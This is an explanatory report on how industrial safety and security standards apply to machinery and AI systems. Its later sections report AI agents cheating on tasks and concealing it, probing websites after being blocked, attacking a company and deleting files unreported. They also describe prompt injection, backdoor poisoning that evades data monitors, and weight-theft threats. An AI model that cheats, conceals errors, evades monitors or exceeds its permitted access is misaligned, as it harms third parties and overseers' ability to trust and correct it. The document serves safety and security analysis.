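The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. The original text gave 14 January, but the EU corrected the date within days, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. An amendment of July 2026 requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

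### The missing harmonised standard

EN 50742, which CENELEC is preparing, will give manufacturers a detailed way to meet the duties on corruption. In October 2026 it was a final draft in the formal vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Even after publication, following the standard will not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity until the EU lists it in its Official Journal.

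The delay could be expensive for some manufacturers. For higher-risk machines such as some saws and presses, a manufacturer may certify its own product only if it has followed harmonised standards or EU specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment body. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* that the Commission also planned a guide to the regulation by January 2027, and that one of the working groups writing it deals with corruption.

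Under CENELEC's draft of December 2025, the designer first identifies all hazards and then assesses the threats. The designer must not consider how likely the machine is to become a target, because nobody can predict that, but does rate how likely an attempt is to succeed, based on the attacker's capability, the opportunity and the machine's exposure. The result is a safety-related security level for each safety function, from 0 for a completely isolated system to 3 for one that may connect to the internet. At level 1, for instance, the machine has to check its software at start-up, perhaps with a simple checksum, while at level 3 it has to use cryptographic checks both at start-up and during operation.

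Companies that already use IEC 62443 can choose another route, which requires selected measures at SL 2 for most of the foundational requirements and none for confidentiality. A manufacturer could therefore follow it fully and still sell a machine not designed to resist a group like the one behind Triton.

The draft also states that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards" and can only defeat the protection against existing ones. This keeps the threat assessment manageable but relies heavily on the hazard analysis, because the threat assessment will not reveal a hazard that the team has missed, such as ten valves closing at the same time.

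Security measures, in turn, must not harm functional safety. The draft's example is a cryptographic function that lengthens a safety function's response time, the same problem that the vessel's gateway caused.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they relate to safety. It would cover new models of the vessel's logic solver and the software on the engineering workstation. The manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide security updates during a support period. That period must reflect how long the product is expected to be in use, and is normally at least five years.

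One provision extends the duties into the supply chain, and Huehn's *CRA for Manufacturers* breaks it down into four requirements. If the maker of the logic solver finds a flaw in a communication library it bought from another company, it must report the flaw to that company, fix it in its own product, pass on the fix, and do so in a machine-readable format where appropriate.

The act also requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions. This should help the safety team, which can test a small patch more quickly than a new version of the whole program. However, the act does not require the owner to install the patch.

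Under the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the act applies, but the other duties apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after December 2027. The supplier of a logic solver installed in 2015 may therefore have to report an exploited flaw to the authorities but have no duty under the act to repair it.

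Supporting standards are still being prepared here too, and bodies such as CENELEC have to align them with those for machinery. Without this alignment, the manufacturer of a connected compressor, which falls under both laws, would have to prove much the same thing twice.

### Can a manufacturer rely on the owner's security?

A manufacturer can rely on the owner's protection for some of the risk, but must still do its own work. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be safe when users install and maintain them properly and use them as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. CENELEC's draft allows the designer to take account of the "security context", the protection that the machine's intended surroundings provide. This is close to the security environment in IEC TR 63069, except that the designer has to define it and describe it in the instructions.

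The draft also sets an order of work. The designer must first eliminate vulnerabilities that could lead to a hazardous situation, for example by removing an unnecessary interface. If that is impossible, the designer must mitigate them, for example with a login. The instructions may call for compensating measures by the user only for what remains. One of the draft's examples is an instruction to connect a machine's fieldbus, the network between its controllers and devices, only to a trusted local network.

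Suppose the compressor's manufacturer leaves out a login to save money and prints the same instruction in the manual. The instruction would match the draft's example, but the manufacturer would have skipped the mitigation that should come first. The instruction would be weaker still if the manufacturer knew that most customers connect such compressors to the office network to collect maintenance data, since that makes the connection a foreseeable condition of use. This is an interpretation that no court can have tested, because the regulation does not apply until January.

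The same reasoning limits what component suppliers can pass on. The OPC Foundation can reasonably leave security out of its safety communication specification. But if the compressor's manufacturer builds the specification into its controller, it becomes responsible for the threat assessment and cannot simply leave it to its customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act also lets manufacturers take the operating environment into account in their risk assessment. A flaw that can be exploited only with access to a locked cabinet may deserve less attention than one reachable from the internet. But the act requires manufacturers to tell users about the "security environment provided by the manufacturer". The phrase is almost the same as IEC's, but here the manufacturer provides the protection. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, even if the owner has a good firewall.

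### Who is responsible for what

The Machinery Regulation has no separate category for integrators or plant owners. It assigns the manufacturer's duties according to what a company does, so either can become the manufacturer.

| What happens to the compressor | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|
| A company builds it and sells it under its own name | That company |
| An integrator combines it with other machines to work as a whole, and sells the result under its own name | The integrator, for the assembly |
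| The plant owner builds it for its own use | The owner |
| A distributor changes it in a way that might affect compliance | The distributor |
| The owner or a contractor substantially modifies it | Whoever makes the modification, for the machinery affected |

The manufacturer assumes responsibility for the machine's compliance by signing the EU declaration of conformity. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that the machine meets the sections on corruption and control systems, but only for the requirements the certificate covers. The Cyber Resilience Act defines "manufacturer" more narrowly, counting only companies that market the product, so an owner who writes software for its own plant does not qualify.

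According to a note to clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511, the owner of a process plant usually has the information needed for the security assessment of its safety instrumented system, and can then be responsible for carrying it out. The supplier of the logic solver can provide security features and state their known limits, and the integrator can configure them, but the owner has to find out whether the whole arrangement resists the threats at that site. Laws can also add to the owner's duties. The EU's NIS 2 Directive, for example, requires many companies in sectors such as energy and chemicals to manage their cybersecurity risks.

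This division is least certain for changes made after installation. Suppose the owner connects the compressor to the internet two years after buying it, against the instructions. The European Union counts a change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes one of two kinds of further protection necessary. The first is guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, and the second is measures for stability or mechanical strength. An internet connection clearly increases the risk, but the obvious remedy is a firewall, which may not count as either kind of protection.

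The owner might therefore remove the protection that the manufacturer relied on without taking over the manufacturer's duties. CENELEC's draft does not address this problem, because it leaves out the user's role. But it would require the instructions to describe the security context, so the owner's engineers could check that description before they plug in the cable.

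## What would a security environment for an AI system protect?

No published standard or guidance appears to apply IEC TR 63069 to AI, and IEC does not mention AI in the document's scope. The principle applies as usual to a chemical plant that installs an AI system. Applying it to a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is only an analogy, because such a model has no SIL and there is usually no physical action, such as closing a valve, to take when it fails.

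AI policy already contains a similar idea. The guidelines that Britain and the United States published in 2023, reproduced in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, call cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety of AI systems. That phrase does not specify what a safety evaluator may assume once security is in place.

### AI inside an industrial plant

The vessel's owner might want an AI system to warn operators of dangerous pressure rises. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for such owners from nine agencies in seven countries. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because these models can give plausible but false answers. The agencies expect language models to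 work mostly in the office network, on data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models typically run closer to the equipment.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant network. On the vessel, a data diode could carry pressure readings to a server in the office network. An intruder who took over the AI could then mislead the operators but not send a command to the outlet valve. The agencies also want a person involved wherever AI controls equipment, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails.

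Human supervision protects less than it might seem to. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them and that false alarms distract people, and they advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Dangerous pressure rises occur on the vessel once in ten years, so an AI that gave one false warning a month would give 120 for every real event. Operators would learn to ignore the warnings long before the first real event. The warning may be useful, but the accident calculation should not count it as protection.

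### How close the AI may come to the trip

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their distance from the safety function. Its text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide | A neural network decides when to close the inlet valve |
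| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide | AI looks for signs that the transmitter is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide | AI writes part of the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | AI suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with indirect influence | AI adjusts the outlet valve, which changes how often the pressure rises |
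| D | Outside the safety function, with no influence on it | AI predicts pump maintenance from exported data |

The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing functional safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. Class III has no known set of methods yet that would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, so a neural network that decides when to close the valve would be hard or impossible to justify.

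At level D, the owner can use AI technology of any class and apply the existing concepts of risk reduction, as long as segregation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. The AI may also keep learning while the plant runs, which the scheme does not allow at the other levels. Level D is a kind of security environment whose barrier keeps out the plant's own AI as well as intruders.

Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose an AI controller runs the outlet valve closer to its limits to raise production, and dangerous pressure rises become twice as frequent:

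accident rate = 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 a year

The AI has not changed the trip, yet random failures alone now account for all the risk the owner tolerates. If a good controller instead halves the number of dangerous rises to 0.05 a year, the owner might save money with a trip whose PFDavg is 0.02, because 0.05 × 0.02 still gives the tolerable 0.001 accidents a year. But AI models can become less accurate when a production process changes, and if the rises went back to 0.1 a year, the accident rate would be 0.002, twice the tolerable figure. ISO and IEC include AI that reduces risk in level C only if its failure is not critical, and buying the cheaper trip would make that failure critical.

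*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) classifies its own system as level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent emergency shutdown system with a conventional logic solver carries out the safety function. The equipment is well separated, but the AI could still influence the safety function if an operator bypassed the shutdown system because the prediction looked harmless. An owner who copies this design should therefore forbid bypasses that rely on the prediction.

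### Limits that do not depend on the AI

Where an AI does control equipment, ISO and IEC suggest surrounding it with simpler functions. A monitor can switch to a conventional controller when the AI receives unfamiliar readings or produces an unsafe command. A supervision function can restrict the AI's commands to a range that conventional engineering has shown to be safe. If the range is too narrow, the AI's commands merely follow its limits, and the owner gains nothing from using the AI.

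The range has to allow for delay. Suppose the vessel's pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second and the trip takes 6 seconds to close the inlet valve. The pressure can then rise another 1.2 bar after crossing the limit, so the limit must be at least that far below the dangerous pressure. This margin works equally well whatever caused the AI's bad command, whether a training error or a tampered model.

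The ISO/IEC report divides malicious inputs differently from IEC TR 63069. It leaves inputs that break the software, such as those that cause a buffer overflow, to security standards including IEC 62443. Other inputs make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs without fault, as when a sticker on an object causes an image classifier to mislabel it. For those, the report considers existing standards insufficient and says safety engineers should evaluate the effect themselves. That makes sense because the misleading image comes through the camera the system is supposed to rely on, and a firewall would not stop it. The report does not cover how to control the attacker.

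A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists its first part as requirements for use with functional safety standards. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which will include general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

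### What an evaluation of a general-purpose model assumes

Before releasing a general-purpose model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Suppose the model has this ability, so the company puts a filter in front of it. Evaluators send harmful requests and find that the filter misses 0.5% of them. That figure describes the company's own service on the day of the test, and it holds for the public only if nobody has stolen or altered anything the test relied on.

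The most important asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The table lists the evaluators' assumptions about each asset.

| Asset | Assumption | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (theft) | Nobody else can run the model without the filter | Few people with access, and a limit on outgoing data | Testers try to copy the weights, and staff catch them |
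| Weights (alteration) | The model in use is the one the evaluators tested | Two people approve every change | A digital fingerprint of the running model matches the tested one |
| Training data | Nobody planted examples that change the model's behaviour | Records of where data came from and who changed it | Auditors trace a sample of the data back to its source |
| Test results | The scores are genuine, and the model had not seen the questions | Restricted test questions, and logs that nobody can edit | An outside team repeats some of the tests |
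| Safeguards | The filter still works and covers every route to the model | Controlled changes, and an alarm if the filter stops | Testers send harmful requests through every live route |

Stealing the model's weights invalidates the evaluation in the same way that an intruder invalidates the PFDavg calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that people send the company's service 1,000 harmful requests a year, and that once in a hundred years someone steals the weights and obtains 10,000 harmful answers from the copy.

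harmful answers = (1,000 × 0.005) + (0.01 × 10,000) = 5 + 100 = 105 a year

A filter ten times as good would reduce the total only to 100.5, because the filter's miss rate does not appear in the second term. Halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 55. The sum counts answers, which are a poor measure of harm, and nobody knows the real rate of theft any better than they know the rate of attacks on safety systems. But the sum still shows why a company cannot make up for poor security with a better filter.

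Theft is also harder to reverse than tampering with the vessel's trip. The owner of a tampered logic solver can reload the approved program, but a company cannot get back a stolen copy of its weights. If it discovers the theft a year later, it can only plan for the consequences. Confidentiality had the lowest security target on the vessel, but it needs the highest for the weights of a dangerous model.

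Alteration is easier to detect, because a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, in practice changes whenever anyone changes the file. If the fingerprint of the running model matches the one recorded at the test, the evaluators know it is the model they tested. A match does not show that the model was sound to begin with, because if someone tampered with it before the test, the recorded fingerprint was computed from the altered file.

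The training data therefore needs its own protection. *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security* (2025), an article in a company journal, notes that attackers can manipulate a model through its training data without access to the algorithm. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends controlling the data throughout the model's life, including its origin and the rights to access it. It also warns about training on rented computers. Encryption keeps the data secret there, but manipulated data can leave a fault that ordinary tests do not trigger. If a model is trained on much of the public internet, the company can control the data only after collecting it, so this assumption will always be weaker than the others.

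Tampering with test results takes the least skill, since the attacker only needs to change a number in a spreadsheet. Accidentally including the test questions in the training data can do the same damage. The model may then refuse exactly those requests but still answer similar ones, making both the filter and the model look better than they are. Keeping some questions outside the company would guard against both tampering and accidental leaks.

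The safeguards need checking most often because the company changes them most often. A filter might cover the public website but not a new tool that customers use to connect their own software. The list of routes to the model, like the list of routes to the vessel's trip, goes out of date whenever someone adds a connection.

### Security levels for model weights

The protection for each row of the table should be planned against a particular kind of attacker, as the levels in IEC 62443 are. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, introduced the first widely used scale for the security of model weights. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, which do not correspond to those of IEC 62443 despite their similar names.

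| RAND level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

Developers have since begun to use the scale in their policies. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security at about RAND's level 2 for some dangerous abilities and at higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification and transfer. The law therefore covers both assumptions about weights in the table, whereas RAND's levels are mainly about theft.

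Anthropic wrote its own standard, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than a hundred security controls for its model Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This limit works because weights are large. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and only 1 gigabyte an hour can leave unnoticed, a thief needs about six weeks to copy it, and the security team has that long to detect the theft. The limit doesn't protect small files, since a thief could copy a 10-megabyte set of secret test questions in 36 seconds at the same rate.

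The standard explicitly excludes the most sophisticated state attackers from the threats it was meant to stop. This is useful to a safety evaluator in the same way as the list of threats and kinds of attacker that Ladkin wanted in a security environment. If evaluators think theft by a state is likely, they know that the filter's results do not cover it.

A published level is only a target. Testing by outsiders is the most useful recent step towards showing what a developer achieves. In 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's security systems and the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Although the result was unfavourable, it is stronger evidence than a policy document because the company can now repair the weaknesses and test again. It covers only the systems that the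 tester examined.

### Is security a condition of the safety case?

Developers' frameworks generally treat security and deployment safeguards as separate requirements. Security keeps others from taking the model, while deployment safeguards limit what users can do with it on the company's own service.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability needs security controls, even if it stays inside the company. It also needs safeguards against misuse before the company releases it to the public. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise had one standard for security and another for deployment, and the company brought both into force together for Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lists security and deployment mitigations separately for each dangerous ability.

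None of these texts formally makes one requirement a condition of the other, but Google DeepMind gives a reason to link them. Someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, whereas a poor filter does not usually make the weights easier to steal. Safety therefore depends on security more than the reverse, as IEC TR 63069 assumes.

Setting the requirements side by side has a weakness that plant engineers would recognise. A company that met the deployment requirement and failed the security requirement would break its own policy, but the evaluators' report would still give the filter's miss rate as 0.5%. The report would be less misleading if it stated the assumed security level and the date of the last test, and if the company had to withdraw the result after a theft.

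A framework can also change faster than a technical standard. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave up its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. It now publishes risk reports on its models, and these could state what a safety argument assumes about security. Outsiders could then challenge those assumptions more easily than if the company left them to its security team.

### Protecting the model without shutting out evaluators

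IEC TR 63069 also asks security engineers not to degrade safety functions. In AI, the safety activity that security measures are most likely to hinder is evaluation. Weights are safest when almost nobody has access to them, but an outside evaluator may need to use the model without its filter, read its full written reasoning, or train it further to see what it can do. A security team that refused all three would protect the weights, but the public would have to rely on the company's own account of the danger.

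*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a way for outsiders to evaluate a model without the company sending its weights anywhere. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

How much this adds to the risk of theft depends on what the six people can reach. Adding six people increases the number with access by 0.6% if a thousand employees already have it, but by 60% if only ten people can copy the weights. Evaluators rarely need to copy weights, because they can send requests, read records and run experiments on the company's computers. The limit on outgoing data applies to them as to everyone else. Their notes also need protection, since a list of ways around the filter would be valuable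 to an attacker. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

Access can also improve security. METR found the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems only because the company let a tester in. Keeping outsiders away to protect the weights would have left those vulnerabilities in place.

Some redactions are necessary because a public description of a weak point in the monitoring system would help an attacker. But the company under evaluation chooses the redactions, and it might remove a passage that is merely embarrassing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR's published review discusses the redactions as well as the company's argument. Readers still cannot see the redacted text, but they can read the opinion of an organization that has seen it.

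An evaluator also has to check that the document the company publishes is the one they reviewed, which is like comparing the program running on a logic solver with the approved copy. When METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report in May, it based an updated review on changes it expected in the public version. It committed to publishing a further review if the final text contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

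Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than the six METR staff and more limited rights to publish. Some difference is reasonable, since a team that tests only the filter does not need internal records. Each evaluator should still report what the company did not let them test, because readers may otherwise mistake a missing result for a good one.

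## Where does separating AI safety from AI security break down?

A security environment is practical for a plant because most outsiders don't need access to the safety trip, but many AI systems have to accept messages from strangers. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that works through many steps with software tools, to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send the agent a message.

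*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field much as plant engineers do. AI safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, while AI security means protecting the system from malicious people. A misread invoice is clearly a safety problem and a stolen password a security problem, but the division is much less clear when a hostile email steers an AI agent, when training data changes the model, or when the agent breaks its rules with no attacker involved.

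### Hostile instructions in ordinary messages

A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. For example, an attacker might add a false notice of the supplier's new bank account to an invoice that an AI payment agent will process.

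A firewall can protect the vessel's logic solver because the transmitter sends only pressure readings, and the firewall can block everything else. The payment agent, however, needs to read free text, and a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. The hostile email may come from a real supplier's hacked account and contain no malicious software. A mail filter can remove known attacks, but a newly worded one is hard to tell from ordinary correspondence.

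Public competitions show roughly how often attacks on models succeed. In spring 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, invited people to try to make AI agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. In a November 2026 competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. The two competitions used different models, so the lower overall figure is not good evidence of progress.

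Even a 0.3% success rate per attempt is high when the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.997^*n*, which is about 50% after 230 attempts and 95% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because skilled attackers learn from their failures and many other people never succeed. In November, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. The defender may also notice a thousand strange emails and block the sender.

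A second model could screen the emails, but its failures would not be independent of the agent's. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of successful attacks in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on other models. Suppose the agent and the screening model are each fooled by 3% of hostile emails. If their failures were independent, 0.09% of hostile emails would fool both. If 30% of the emails that fool the agent also fool the screening model, the figure is 0.9%, ten times as much.

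This affects which users an evaluation result applies to. A filter that misses 0.5% of a fixed set of harmful requests may miss about the same share when people ask plainly, but not when someone rewords a request until it gets through. Qi and colleagues explain more generally that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it.

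The assumption that security countermeasures are effective is hard to apply to AI models, because one of the main countermeasures against prompt injection is training the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. The security team cannot declare this training effective without the people who train and test the model, who are usually the safety team. No current model would justify that declaration anyway. Gray Swan reported in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 leading models, and that attacks succeeded against all 13.

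### Training data that passes inspection

The payment agent's owner might fine-tune the model (train it further) on a narrower set of examples, such as past invoices. Someone who can add examples to that set might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. The obvious countermeasure is to screen the data before training.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a screen at Anthropic. A Claude model had to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developer's intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. *Claude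 Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded in every run and that the result also held for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight model.

The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would rarely have the monitor to practise against, and Anthropic has other defences. But an insider might have it, and so might an AI agent that helps to train new models. In a related study of poisoned data for safety filters, Anthropic names both a malicious insider and a misaligned AI as possible culprits. The damage to the filter is the same in both cases, although the insider would normally be the security team's concern and the misaligned AI the safety team's.

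A better monitor for individual examples might still not be enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied training data that has little effect alone but creates a backdoor once someone adds clean data. In the main experiment, a small language model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for them mentioned the user name Michael. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model in different ways.

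| Training data | German answers to questions mentioning Michael |
|---|---|
| The poisoned lists alone | 0% |
| Twenty times as many poisoned lists, no clean ones | At most 4% |
| The original poisoned lists plus twenty times as many clean ones | 72% |

The model trained on the mixture answered in English when the question contained another name or none. A harmful version of the experiment had a smaller effect. Trained on poisoned data alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present, about as often as an untrained copy did. Adding clean data raised this to 15.7% but did not change the rate without the trigger.

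Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training tends to link the hidden trait to the task, and answers to questions about anything else show no sign of it. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, break that link and leave the trigger as the only thing that predicts the trait. The study used small language models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. However, fine-tuning sets often combine similar data from several sources.

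For the payment agent, a security team might test each supplier's past invoices separately and correctly report that none of them alters the model. The final mixture could still contain a backdoor, and the safety team would miss it too unless one of its test questions happened to include the trigger. The teams could make detection more likely without merging if the security team listed the features that appear in only one source of data and the safety team added them to its test questions.

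### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An agent can also break its rules when nobody has attacked it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated without being told to. Most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibited it.

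*Deviant Machines* (2026) describes three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents retrieving data for ordinary work tried to exploit websites that they could not query normally. One agent probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site for a weakness minutes after the site's protection had blocked a download. It then fetched the same public file from an agency test server. This would have looked like an intrusion to the agency's security staff, but the agent's owner had no intruder to find because the agent was using internet access that its task required.

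Much larger incidents have happened during testing. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

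The models that cheat least are not necessarily the best at resisting attackers. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating. A buyer who looked at only one of these results could easily choose the wrong model for the payment agent.

### Why a cheating rate is not a PFDavg

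A cheating rate is not a PFDavg, so it can't validly be compared with SIL ranges. If it were, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% (0.008) would fall in the SIL 2 range, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% (0.041) would fall in the SIL 1 range.

PFDavg is the average probability that a protection fails when it is needed, after something else has gone wrong. The payment agent is closer to the vessel's ordinary control system, and its cheating is closer to a dangerous pressure rise. If the agent cheated on 0.8% of 10,000 invoices a year, it would place 80 demands a year on the next check. That check's probability of failure would be the counterpart of PFDavg.

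Even as an estimate of how often problems arise, the published rate applies only to Gray Swan's mix of scenarios. An owner needs a weighted average:

cheating rate in use = sum of (share of the work that resembles each scenario × cheating rate in that scenario)

An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. If half of the owner's work resembled that one scenario, the model would cheat 10% of the time in use. The averages are also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%.

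A model's cheating rate also depends on how its instructions are worded, whereas a valve's failure rate does not depend on the wording of a work order. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, with all 1,518 runs checked individually. Strict warnings against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Some of the remaining cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment.

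Finally, PFDavg depends on tests that reveal hidden faults. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because that monitor may miss some cases. An agent may also hide its mistakes, whereas a seized valve cannot behave differently when it is tested. *Deviant Machines* describes how, while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote themselves notes about concealing errors and often followed them. A monitor that covered 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later.

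The rates are still useful for choosing between models because the gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is far larger than the uncertainty. But they are not suitable for an accident calculation without evidence from the owner's own tasks.

### The case for joint work

Qi and colleagues argue that AI risk management must explicitly include both safety and security, mainly because safety measures often work only while nobody is trying to defeat them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safety measure that stops people who ask once and give up. A determined person will look for a way around the refusals, and making them withstand those attempts is a security problem.

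Separating safety from security can also mean that security gets left out. A 2023 technical report on a language model by Touvron and colleagues uses the word "safety" 299 times. It uses "security" only five times, and never to refer to attacks on AI. American medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but regulators had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure that they also considered cybersecurity, and new legislation followed in 2022. Word counts are weak evidence about what a company does, but the medical case suggests that a safety process does not automatically expand to cover attacks.

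Safety and security can also conflict. Training a model on deliberately misleading inputs makes it harder to fool, but can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. A payment agent trained to distrust every instruction in an email might ignore a supplier's genuine request to correct an invoice. The safety and security teams have to decide together how many missed corrections to accept for each fraud prevented.

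*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats the two as distinct disciplines but proposes a single framework for managing both kinds of risk. It recommends teams with mixed expertise, and monitoring for both dangerous anomalies and signs of a break-in. Shared monitoring seems the most useful proposal. When the payment agent sends money to an unknown account, nobody knows at first whether the cause is a hostile email, a backdoor or the agent's own shortcut. If each team monitors only for its own kind of cause, each may decide that the payment is the other's problem.

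Both papers argue from examples and principles. Neither compares companies that combined AI safety and AI security work with companies that kept them separate, so the evidence is even weaker for AI than for industrial plants.

### The case for separate teams

Qi and colleagues also make much of the case for keeping the disciplines separate. Safety work has to consider how people use a system and how its mistakes harm them, while security work requires skill in thinking like an attacker and building defences that hold when the attacker adapts. A company that merged the teams might become weaker at one of the two.

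The two fields also have good reasons to measure success differently. Safety teams often want a low average rate of harm, while security teams want to know the worst an attacker can do and may reject a defence after one successful attack. A single team with a security outlook might therefore discard a filter that prevents many accidents because an expert can bypass it. A team with a safety outlook might make the opposite mistake and trust the filter because its average results look good.

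Studying security separately can also be valuable before any harm occurs. Qi and colleagues argue that a broken safeguard is a failure in itself, even if the model's answer is useless. They are replying to critics of jailbreak research, who sometimes point out that a model's answer about building a bomb is too naive to help anyone. Researchers who learn to protect safeguards on weak models will be better prepared when stronger models give answers that could help someone do harm.

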